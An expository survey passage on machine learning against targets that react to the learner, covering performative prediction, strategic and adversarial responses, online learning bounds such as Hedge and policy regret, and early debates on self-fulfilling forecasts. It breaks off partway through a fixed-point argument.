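# Learning against a target that responds to the learner

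## Targets that stay fixed and targets that respond

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes past examples and returns a model, a rule for predicting new cases. A spam filter learns from old emails which new ones to block, and a bank's scoring model learns from old loans which new applicants will probably default. The theory that explains why this works mostly assumes that using a model doesn't change the source of the data, but often it does. Spammers reword their messages once a filter catches them, and drivers crowd onto a road that an app has just marked as clear. A *responsive target* is a source of data or outcomes that changes because of what the learner does.

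The worry that a prediction can change its target is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity and change the predicted outcome. Morgenstern thought this separated forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones and made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Machine learning developed around a formal model in which predictions cannot affect outcomes.

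### The guarantee for a fixed source

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For a yes-or-no label, it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for a quantity, it is often the squared error. Let P be the probability distribution that produces the cases and their correct answers. The *risk* R(f) of a model f is its average loss over P. The learner can't compute R(f) because P is unknown, so it usually computes S(f), the average loss on a sample of n examples, and chooses the model with the lowest S(f) from some class of models.

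The standard guarantee is that this best fit to the sample approaches the best model in the class as n grows, provided the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the class is not too rich. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, derive this guarantee in three steps, given here for a class of m models and losses between 0 and 1.

1. Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. By the law of large numbers S(f) closes in on R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed: the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
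2. The learner chooses its model after looking, so the sample has to be accurate for all m models at once. The chance that it misleads about at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2m·exp(−2nε²).
3. Suppose every gap is below ε. Call the best fit to the sample f̂ and the truly best model f*. Then R(f̂) ≤ S(f̂) + ε ≤ S(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε. The middle inequality holds because f̂ has the lowest sample loss of all.

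With a thousand models, 2,500 examples and ε = 0.05, the chance is over 99 percent that the chosen model errs at most ten percentage points more often than the best one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the version for infinite classes, in which a measure of the class's richness replaces m.

Step 1 relies on the fixed distribution P in two ways. The law of large numbers requires every example to come from P, and the true risk R(f) is an average over P. Sterkenburg states that without a single distribution the true risk has no stable definition, so the problem arises before anyone tries to estimate it.

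Now suppose a bank collects its data while an old model φ is in use, and then deploys a new model θ. Let D(θ) be the distribution of applicants once θ is in force; the function D is called the *distribution map*. All three steps still hold for D(φ), so θ is nearly the best model for the people who applied under φ, but the bank will use it on the people who apply under θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the bank's loss after deployment into the risk of θ on D(φ) and the change in that risk when D(θ) replaces D(φ). A larger sample gathered under φ improves the estimate of the risk on D(φ) but not the estimate of the change.

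### Four ways for the data to change

Weather is a clear example of a source that drifts on its own. A forecasting model can become less accurate as the climate warms and the seasons change, but its forecasts don't affect the weather. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) names weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common, and gives the ageing of a hospital's patients as a medical example of drift with an outside cause.

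Traffic forecasts produce a *reflexive response*, a change in the outcome caused by people who act on a prediction without trying to defeat it. An app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills. A reflexive response can also make a prediction come true. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate for the risk, and the higher payments cause the default. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how route advice affects traffic in ten large US cities. On alternating days over six months, Google Maps steered drivers away from roughly a hundred congested road segments per city. Under 2 percent of trips got different advice, and median speeds on those segments rose by about 2 percent.

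Loan applicants give a *strategic response* when they change something to get a better result from a rule, with no aim of harming the learner. Borrowers can open or close accounts to raise a credit score, as *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) notes. How far people go depends on how difficult or expensive the change is. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app for 1,557 people in Kenya that imitated lenders who score customers by their phone use, and paid participants to alter particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and participants shifted texts, which cost little to send, more than calls.

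Spammers give an *adversarial response*, a change made to raise the learner's loss. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early spam filters worked well until senders began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. It also explains that methods built for drifting data do not solve this problem, because they let the source change over time but not in response to the filter.

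The line between strategic and adversarial responses is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes Timothy Connor, a Maryland resident whose quiet street had become a shortcut for users of the navigation app Waze. Every rush hour Connor reported a fake wreck or speed trap there, until the app shut him out after two weeks. His motive was strategic, since he had an ordinary private interest in fewer cars, but his method was adversarial because it could work only by making the app's map wrong. For the analysis, it matters more how closely the responder's gain tracks the learner's loss. In this case they were not closely tied, because Connor would have had no reason to lie if Waze had stopped sending cars down his street. Even a spammer's gain does not track the filter's loss exactly, since, as Dalvi and colleagues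 point out, a spammer will not disguise an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells the product.

Real data usually mix these sources. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from a source that drifts on its own and the remaining 1 − α responds to the deployed model. Ordinary drift detectors can show that the data have changed but not which source caused the change, so Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment. For some of the incoming cases, they replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary checkerboard of labels, swap the labels at set intervals, and test whether cases become more or less frequent depending on the label they got. On artificial data with no feedback, the test gave a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs. Another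 drawback is that some people receive arbitrary predictions.

### Fixed points and repetition

In the simplest case, the learner publishes a forecast x, which is a single number, and then observes f(x), the outcome after people have heard the forecast. The learner publishes f(x) as the next forecast and repeats the process. A *fixed point* is a value of x for which f(x) = x. If the learner publishes a fixed point, the forecast comes true, so the next forecast is the same.

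Take two response rules, x → 0.5x + 1 and x → −1.5x + 1. Each has exactly one fixed point, 2 for the former and 0.4 for the latter, as a line of algebra confirms. Starting both from 0 gives:

| Round | x → 0.5x + 1 | x → −1.5x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | −1.625 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 3.4375 |

Under 0.5x + 1, the forecast's distance to the fixed point halves every round. Under −1.5x + 1, people overreact, so each round the forecast overshoots the fixed point at 0.4 and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. A learner would stay at 0.4 only if it started exactly there.

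The difference is that 0.5x + 1 is a *contraction*, a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction (on the number line, or on any closed region that it maps into itself) has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly approaches that point from any start. A map that is not a contraction may still have a fixed point, and a different procedure may still find it. If the learner facing −1.5x + 1 moves only halfway from its old forecast to the new outcome, the rule becomes x → −0.25x + 0.5. The fixed point is still 0.4, and the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.40625, … now approaches it. If instead half of the outcome comes from people who never hear the forecast, the slope shrinks from −1.5 to −0.75 and plain repetition converges, though usually to a different point. Lee and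 Zrnic prove the general form of this for retrained models, where a share α of outside influence multiplies the contraction factor by 1 − α.

### Responders with aims of their own

When the people who respond are choosing among actions, game theory is a natural way to describe them. An agent's *best response* is the action that benefits it most, given what the others are doing. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models applicants for whom acceptance is worth 1 and rejection is worth −1. A rejected applicant's best response is therefore to alter their record whenever some change costing less than 2 would get them accepted. In the paper's example, a college uses the number of books at home to predict success, so parents fill an attic with unread books.

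A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose a filter has time to check each email for only one of two tricks, A or B, and a spammer uses one of them. The filter wins if the choices match, and the spammer wins otherwise. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, because the loser would always gain by switching. In the equilibrium, each side picks A or B by a fair coin toss.

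A *Stackelberg equilibrium* suits a different order of play, in which one player commits first, knowing that the others will best-respond. Suppose a college wants students with an honest score of 60 or more, and every applicant can use coaching to add up to ten points and will do so if it helps them get in. A cutoff of 60 admits everyone with an honest score of 50 or more. A college that anticipates the coaching announces a cutoff of 70 and admits exactly the students it wants. Hardt and colleagues chose this kind of game because the zero-sum model fits admissions badly, since both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

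### What it means to converge

Suppose the filter and the spammer start on A and take turns choosing the best response to the other's current choice. The spammer moves to B, the filter follows, the spammer returns to A, the filter follows again, and the cycle repeats forever. Whether this process converges depends on which quantity must settle.

The current strategies never converge, so *last-iterate convergence*, in which the model currently in use approaches a limit, fails. *Average convergence* holds, since over a long run each side has used A half the time, which matches the equilibrium. This is a weaker result than it may sound, because the average describes a filter that tosses a coin, and no such filter was running at any point in the cycle.

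The other common measure is *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action on the sequence that actually occurred. If regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero, the learner does as well in the long run as any single action would have done on that sequence. In the cycle, the filter misses half the emails, and "always check A" would also have missed half of them, so the filter's regret per round goes to zero even though the cycle never settles. This comparison holds the emails fixed, but if the filter had checked A every time, the spammer would have used B every time and got everything through.

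Regret is also useful when the world drifts on its own as well as responding to the learner. The resting point then moves, and there may be no single model to settle on. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the learner's loss with that of a moving sequence of resting points. Their bound for a learner that keeps retraining grows with the total distance those points move.

### Existence, computation, learning and quality

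Claims that a learner "reaches equilibrium" often conflate four questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether anyone can compute it, whether ordinary learning reaches it, and whether it is a good outcome. Even if the answer to one is yes, the others remain mostly open.

A fixed point or equilibrium does not always exist. The rule x → x + 1 has no fixed point, and the filter game has no equilibrium unless the players can randomize. Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be hard to compute. For the spam problem, Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that, when each possible disguise has either a unit cost or an infinite one, an equilibrium always exists and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible emails. But the calculation needs the exact probability of every email, and the numbers of possible emails and filters grow very quickly. Five yes-or-no features allow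 32 different emails and over four billion different filters. Dalvi and colleagues expect the general problem to be intractable.

Learning may fail to reach a point that is easy to compute, as it does with −1.5x + 1. Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual commercial practice, in which a firm keeps its scoring rule secret and refits it from time to time, and found that the back-and-forth with customers could converge slowly or not at all.

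Retraining can converge to a forecast that doesn't have the lowest loss, which is easy to overlook once convergence has been proved. For example, the well-behaved rule 0.5x + 1 from earlier could give the average outcome, with individual outcomes having a standard deviation of x/2, so that higher forecasts make the world less predictable. Retraining on squared error still converges to 2, where the forecast is right on average and the expected loss is 1. A forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.5, the lowest available, but a learner that retrains would not stay there. It would see an average outcome of 1.5 and move back up towards 2.

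## Learning when an adversary chooses the data

The guarantee for a fixed source requires independent draws from one distribution. *Online learning* theory drops that requirement. Examples arrive one at a time, the learner predicts each label before seeing it, and an adversary may choose every example. A guarantee that holds in this setting also covers data that drift and people who respond for their own reasons. Such guarantees exist, but they are weaker than they seem once the data react to the learner.

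### Thresholds on a line

A threshold classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 labels x "yes" if x is at least some cutoff c and "no" otherwise. Suppose some true cutoff produces the labels and the learner has to find it.

Thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn from independent samples. The usual measure of a class's richness is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points to which the class can give every combination of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label, but no cutoff labels the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no". A good rule puts the cutoff at the smallest "yes" seen so far. After n examples, this rule errs on the next one only if it is a "yes" smaller than every earlier "yes". Independent draws are equally likely to come in any order, so the smallest "yes" among n + 1 examples comes last with probability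 at most 1/(n + 1). After 99 examples, the chance of an error is at most 1 percent.

Now let an adversary choose the points and announce the labels, with a deterministic learner whose answers it can work out in advance.

1. The adversary presents 0.5. If the learner answers "yes", the adversary announces "no", which puts the cutoff above 0.5. If the learner answers "no", the adversary announces "yes", which puts the cutoff at 0.5 or below.
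2. The adversary presents the midpoint of the interval that remains and again announces the opposite of the learner's answer.
3. It repeats this for as long as it likes.

The learner is wrong in every round, so after 20 rounds it has made 20 mistakes, even though it has located the cutoff to within a millionth. The adversary never contradicts itself, since some cutoff in the remaining interval fits all the labels.

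Randomizing helps the learner only a little. The adversary can choose each label by tossing a fair coin, so that any learner errs half the time on average while some cutoff still fits all the labels. It can toss all the coins before the game starts, so it need not react to the learner. The learner keeps making mistakes because the adversary can place each point where the earlier labels give no help.

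### Littlestone dimension

The adversary's possible moves form a tree. The root is 0.5, the next level holds 0.25 and 0.75, and each further level holds the midpoints of the intervals between the points above it. A class of models *shatters* such a tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some model in the class gives exactly the labels along that path. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the depth of the deepest complete tree that it shatters. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this tree to show that the dimension is infinite for thresholds, because every interval has a midpoint and so the tree can be extended to any depth.

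The Littlestone dimension d of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when some model in the class is always right. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) credits this theorem to Littlestone's work of 1988. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than d mistakes, because the adversary in the attack above walks down a tree of depth d and forces d mistakes. To guarantee at most d, the learner keeps a list of the models that fit all the labels so far. When a new example arrives, it splits the list by the label each model gives. The two parts can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new example would make a tree of depth d + 1. The learner predicts the label of the part with the higher dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension of its list, which can happen at most d times.

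For a finite class, the Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. A learner that predicts by majority vote among the models that have made no mistakes so far never makes more mistakes than this logarithm, because each of its mistakes eliminates at least half of those models. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with one possible cutoff at each, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes. If scores are stored to 50 binary digits, it makes at most 50. The infinite dimension of thresholds therefore depends on infinite precision, which no real adversary has. Richer classes are a more practical worry, because a bound of 50 mistakes for each of a thousand features allows 50,000 mistakes in total.

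A learner can sometimes keep its mistakes finite even when the class has infinite dimension. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) distinguishes classes with trees of every finite depth from classes with a single tree of infinite depth, and proves that a learner can keep its mistakes finite exactly when no infinite tree exists. For example, cutoffs at the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … have trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree. The learner answers "no" until its first mistake, at some number x. The cutoff is then x or less, so a majority vote makes at most log₂ x further mistakes. The total is finite, but its size depends on the x the adversary chooses.

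### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

All of this assumes that some model is always right. Usually none is, and then no learner can limit its mistakes in absolute terms, so the theory compares the learner with the best model in the class. (*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) notes that the Littlestone dimension governs the bounds in this case too.) Let the learner choose among N actions, which could be ten spam rules or ten forecasters. In round t, action a has a loss ℓ_t(a) between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a_t. In symbols, its regret after T rounds is

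R_T = Σ ℓ_t(a_t) − min_a Σ ℓ_t(a),

where both sums run over the T rounds.

*Hedge*, also called multiplicative weights, keeps regret *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. Every action starts with weight 1. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of action a by exp(−ηℓ_t(a)), where η is a small learning rate, and picks its next action at random with probabilities proportional to the weights. The proof is based on how the total weight W changes over the rounds.

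1. In one round, W shrinks by the average of exp(−ηℓ_t(a)) under the algorithm's own probabilities. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, this factor is at most exp(−ηh_t + η²/8), where h_t is the algorithm's expected loss in that round. A large expected loss therefore means a large drop in W.
2. W starts at N. After T rounds it is at most N·exp(−ηH + η²T/8), where H is the algorithm's total expected loss.
3. W is also at least the weight of the best action, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that action's total loss.
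4. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound √(T ln N / 2), the form that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes to Freund and Schapire. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The learning rate is about 0.043, so an action that has lost 100 more than another has about 1/73 of the other's weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, and a million of them would raise it only to 263.

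No algorithm can substantially improve on Hedge's bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the standard argument, in which every loss is a fair coin toss. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2. The best of the N actions has a lower expected loss, and the difference approaches √(T ln N / 2) as N and T grow, which equals Hedge's bound.

Hedge has to randomize. Suppose that the adversary can predict the learner's next choice among ten actions, and each round gives that action a loss of 1 and the other nine a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000. The ten actions have also lost 10,000 between them, so the best has lost at most 1,000, and the regret is at least 9,000. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that an adversary can make any deterministic learner lose every round in this way. For yes-or-no predictions,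 *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) states that if the best expert makes L mistakes, a deterministic learner can't guarantee fewer than 2L, while a randomized one can get close to L. Randomizing protects the learner because, as *Online Learning* (2019) explains, the adversary may know every past draw but has to fix the losses before the current one.

The guarantee is relative to the best fixed action, which may itself perform poorly. If each of ten spam rules misses 40 percent of spam, Hedge may miss 41 percent and still meet its bound. A more serious problem arises when the losses depend on what the learner did, because the comparison uses the losses that actually occurred.

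### Adversaries that react

An *oblivious* adversary chooses losses without regard to the learner's past actions, while an *adaptive* adversary may take them into account. Which kind a learner faces can depend on the learner's scale. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of a stock market, which is oblivious to an investor whose trades are too small to move prices. An adaptive adversary doesn't have to be hostile. In an example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a discount on a new product may lead people to try it, like it and later buy it at full price.

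Hedge's bound on regret still holds against adaptive adversaries, but it no longer means much. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) write the loss in round t as f_t(x₁, …, x_t), a function of all the learner's actions so far. Regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum of f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), which is the loss from playing y in every round while the adversary keeps reacting to the actions the learner actually took. No learner could be in that position. A learner could even achieve low regret by finding an action that provokes the adversary into making every option equally bad, and then repeating it.

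Their alternative is *policy regret*, which compares the learner with a fixed action that the adversary would also have reacted to:

expected Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The two measures agree for oblivious adversaries, but for adaptive ones policy regret can be higher or lower than regret. In the previous section's spam game, the filter's regret per round went to zero, but its policy regret was minus one half per round, because a filter that checked for a single trick throughout would have missed every email.

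Arora and colleagues give a short proof that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Some action y has a positive probability p of being the learner's first choice. The adversary assigns zero loss to every action in round 1. If the learner chose y in that round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in all later rounds, and otherwise it keeps assigning zero. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing any action other than y would have lost nothing. With k actions, some action has p of at least 1/k, so ten actions and 10,000 rounds give a policy regret of at least about 1,000. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round. A better algorithm wouldn't help, since the learner makes the mistake before it has any data and can't undo it.

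The two measures can differ widely even in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The table gives the learner's results over T rounds.

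| Learner's strategy | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |
| Always cooperate | 3T | 2T | 0 |

A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because defecting was the best reply to an opponent that defected from round 2 onwards. But constant cooperation would have earned 3 a round, so its policy regret is about 2 a round. For a learner that always cooperates, regret is measured against the 5 a round that defection would have earned if the opponent had kept cooperating regardless.

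Against tit-for-tat, no learner can do well by both measures. Defection scores at least 1 point more than cooperation in any single round, so a learner with low regret must defect nearly always, which yields only about 1 point a round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that such conflicts can arise even when the adversary's memory is short. They also find that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a few changed moves by the opponent shift their probabilities only slightly. Hedge is stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat isn't, because changing one of the opponent's moves switches its next move between certain cooperation and certain defection.

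### Holding an action for a block of rounds

The impossibility proof relies on an adversary that remembers all of the learner's past actions. An adversary has *memory m* if the losses it assigns depend only on the learner's current action and the m before it. Tit-for-tat, for example, has memory 1. Arora and colleagues give a method for handling adversaries with finite memory that works with almost any existing algorithm.

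They apply it to the *k-armed bandit*, in which the learner chooses among k actions and sees only the loss of the one it chose. The standard algorithm, EXP3, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action and counts unobserved losses as zero, which makes the estimates right on average. Its regret is at most √(7Tk ln k).

The method for bounded memory works as follows.

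1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of length τ, with τ greater than m. At the start of each block the algorithm chooses an action, and the learner holds it for the whole block. The algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.
2. In the first m rounds of a block, the adversary still remembers actions from the previous block. The distortion costs at most m per block, or Tm/τ in total.
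3. For the rest of the block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are exactly what they would have been if the learner had played that action from the beginning.
4. Over T/τ blocks the algorithm has ordinary regret R(T/τ), and each block stands for τ rounds. With the rounds left over at the end, policy regret is at most τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the distortion but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, R grows as the square root of the number of blocks, so the first term grows as √(Tτ) and the second as T/τ. They balance when τ is about T^(1/3), and the policy regret then grows as T^(2/3).

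Playing tit-for-tat in blocks of 100 rounds shows why this works. A block of cooperation after a block of defection earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 99, an average of 2.97. A block of defection after a block of cooperation averages 1.04. EXP3 therefore receives feedback that favours cooperation by almost three to one, whereas feedback from single rounds would have favoured defection.

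Using blocks slows learning. For ten actions, a million rounds and a memory of m = 1, the blocks are about 18 rounds long and the main term of the bound is about 109,000, or 0.11 a round. EXP3's bound on ordinary regret is about 12,700. The learner doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1 and gives no guarantee until the blocks are longer than m. If a firm changes its prices weekly and its customers remember them for a year, it would need blocks of more than 52 weeks, so it would get very few trials.

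### Lower bounds

Arora and colleagues gave no lower bounds and left open whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3). Work over the next six years showed that none can by more than logarithmic factors.

The first step was to study a mild kind of memory, in which an oblivious adversary sets the losses and the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the losses of two actions rise and fall together in a random walk over T rounds, with one action always better by T^(−1/3). A bandit learner that stays with one action sees only the walk and can't tell which action is better. It has to switch to compare them, and because the gap is so small compared with the steps of the walk, it needs about T^(2/3) switches. Making that many adds T^(2/3) in switching costs, but with far fewer the learner can't identify the better action and loses about T^(−1/3)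 per round, which also adds up to T^(2/3).

A random walk goes outside the range from 0 to 1, so this proof had to allow unbounded losses. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) removed that exception by using a walk that takes steps on many scales. Each round's loss adds a random step to the loss of an earlier round. Changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0 gives the number of that earlier round, so round 180 builds on round 176. In a million rounds, each loss is the sum of at most 20 random steps, which keeps the losses in range, and the learner still has to switch to learn anything.

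A learner that sees the losses of all actions doesn't need to switch actions to get information, and it can keep its regret near √T despite switching costs. It loses this advantage against a general adversary with memory, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved for memory 2 and Feng and Loh (2018) proved for memory 1 in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*. In Feng and Loh's construction, the learner incurs in each round the loss of its *previous* action, plus 1 if it has just switched. It therefore learns nothing new from seeing the current loss of every action, since those losses all depend on the same previous action.

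The table gives the growth of the best possible policy regret, without logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of a fixed number of rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. These are worst-case rates, and the bandit bound with switching costs relies on losses that are strongly correlated across rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a bandit learner can again achieve almost √T regret while switching only about log log T times.

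### Smoothed adversaries

Another way to restrict the adversary, besides bounding its memory, is to limit how precisely it can place the data. In each round, a *smoothed* adversary chooses a distribution, which can depend on everything so far, and the example is drawn from it. The distribution can't make any set of examples more than 1/σ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does. When σ is 1, the examples are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted.

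For thresholds, suppose the base distribution is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.01. The halving attack needs each new point to land inside the remaining interval, but the next point now lands in an interval of width w with probability at most 100w. After 17 halvings, that probability is below one in a thousand, so the attack effectively ends.

The learner can use this by running Hedge on a million evenly spaced cutoffs. Over 10,000 rounds, each gap between neighbouring cutoffs contains at most one point on average, and the chance that some gap contains 12 or more is below 1 percent. The best cutoff on the grid is therefore almost as good as the best possible cutoff. Hedge's regret bound for a million actions is 263, so the total regret is at most about 275, whereas an unrestricted adversary can force 5,000 mistakes. The bound depends on the logarithm of 1/σ, so even a little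 randomness in the data is enough to keep regret low.

This grid requires the learner to know the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) removes that requirement by using a version of Hedge that starts with a high learning rate and roughly halves it at each restart. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) studies the same kind of adversary in an economic problem, that of an intermediary between a buyer and a seller.

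Smoothness is a reasonable assumption when people can influence a measurement but not set it exactly, as with a blood test or a credit score built from many records. It is a poor assumption for spam, because the sender chooses every character. By itself, smoothness also does not help with policy regret, because an adversary can punish the learner's first action forever without any precision.

### Recent work on policy regret

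Since the T^(2/3) rate can't be improved for bandits in general, recent papers refine its constants, change the assumptions about the adversary, or compare the learner with something stronger than a fixed action. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) refines the constants by tuning its algorithm to a known memory m, which gives error terms that grow with the cube root of m.

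*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the adversary unlimited memory but requires the total effect of history on the losses to stay within about √T. This assumption suits a large market in which each reaction is slight. It excludes switching costs, which involve only one round of memory but can raise the loss by 1 with a single change of action.

Other work studies *Markov games*, in which the players' actions also change the state of the world, as when a self-driving car shares a road with human drivers. A policy in such a game is a plan for every situation, so there are far too many policies to try one by one. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that bounding the adversary's memory is no longer enough for sublinear policy regret, even if the adversary always follows the same rule and reveals its strategy after each episode. The revealed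 strategy shows only how the adversary reacts to the policy the learner used, and it may react differently to any other policy. Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary is *consistent*, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) assumes a smooth response of this kind and lets the players see only part of the state. The algorithm fits a model of both the world and the adversary, then picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that still fits the data. It keeps that policy until the data contradict the model or the block reaches its maximum length, which doubles each time. Policy regret grows as √T, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate can't be improved. This is slower growth than T^(2/3), but it doesn't contradict the earlier bound because the adversary's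 reaction rule never changes, so everything the learner finds out about it stays true. In the bandit proof, the losses followed a random walk, which made old observations useless.

In all these results, the learner is compared with a fixed action or policy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. It proves that sublinear regret is then impossible unless the comparison strategy changes slowly over time and all the players have imperfect memories.

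Limiting the opponent's memory to m rounds isn't enough for this purpose, because a player can carry information forward in its own actions. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round looks back only one round, yet it defects forever after a single defection by the learner. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past events to fade exponentially. In experiments on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best together but each can safely hunt alone, their measure led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

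The conditions are demanding, though. In a two-player game, one of their efficient algorithms is guaranteed to work only if no difference in history changes the probability of any of the opponent's actions by a factor of more than 8/7. Tit-for-tat goes from certain cooperation to certain defection after one move, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. Their other efficient algorithm allows stronger reactions, but the opponent must keep some randomness in its play and change its strategy only slowly.

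## Forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists and sociologists have long asked whether a public forecast can still come true when it sets off a reflexive response.

### Morgenstern, Merton and the replies of 1954

Morgenstern wrote his 1928 book during a stay at Harvard, where an economic service predicted the business cycle from a set of index curves. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes his objection that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Allowing for the reactions doesn't obviously help, because the forecaster then publishes a different number and people react to that one. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to ride the train to Dover, Moriarty will go there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, and each can keep revising his plan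 in response to the other's without end.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a rumour of insolvency destroys a sound bank, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money and the bank can't repay everyone at once. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both cases. One model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, which prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Another model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, which makes the model look accurate in the hospital's records.

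In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, answered Morgenstern with the same mathematics. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument for a single number between 0 and 1.

1. The outcome has a minimum and a maximum. A vote share, for example, can't be below 0 or above 1.
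2. Each forecast p leads to one definite outcome R(p).
3. R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.
4. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, it can't be higher. The difference R(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. A continuous quantity can't do this without being zero somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p.

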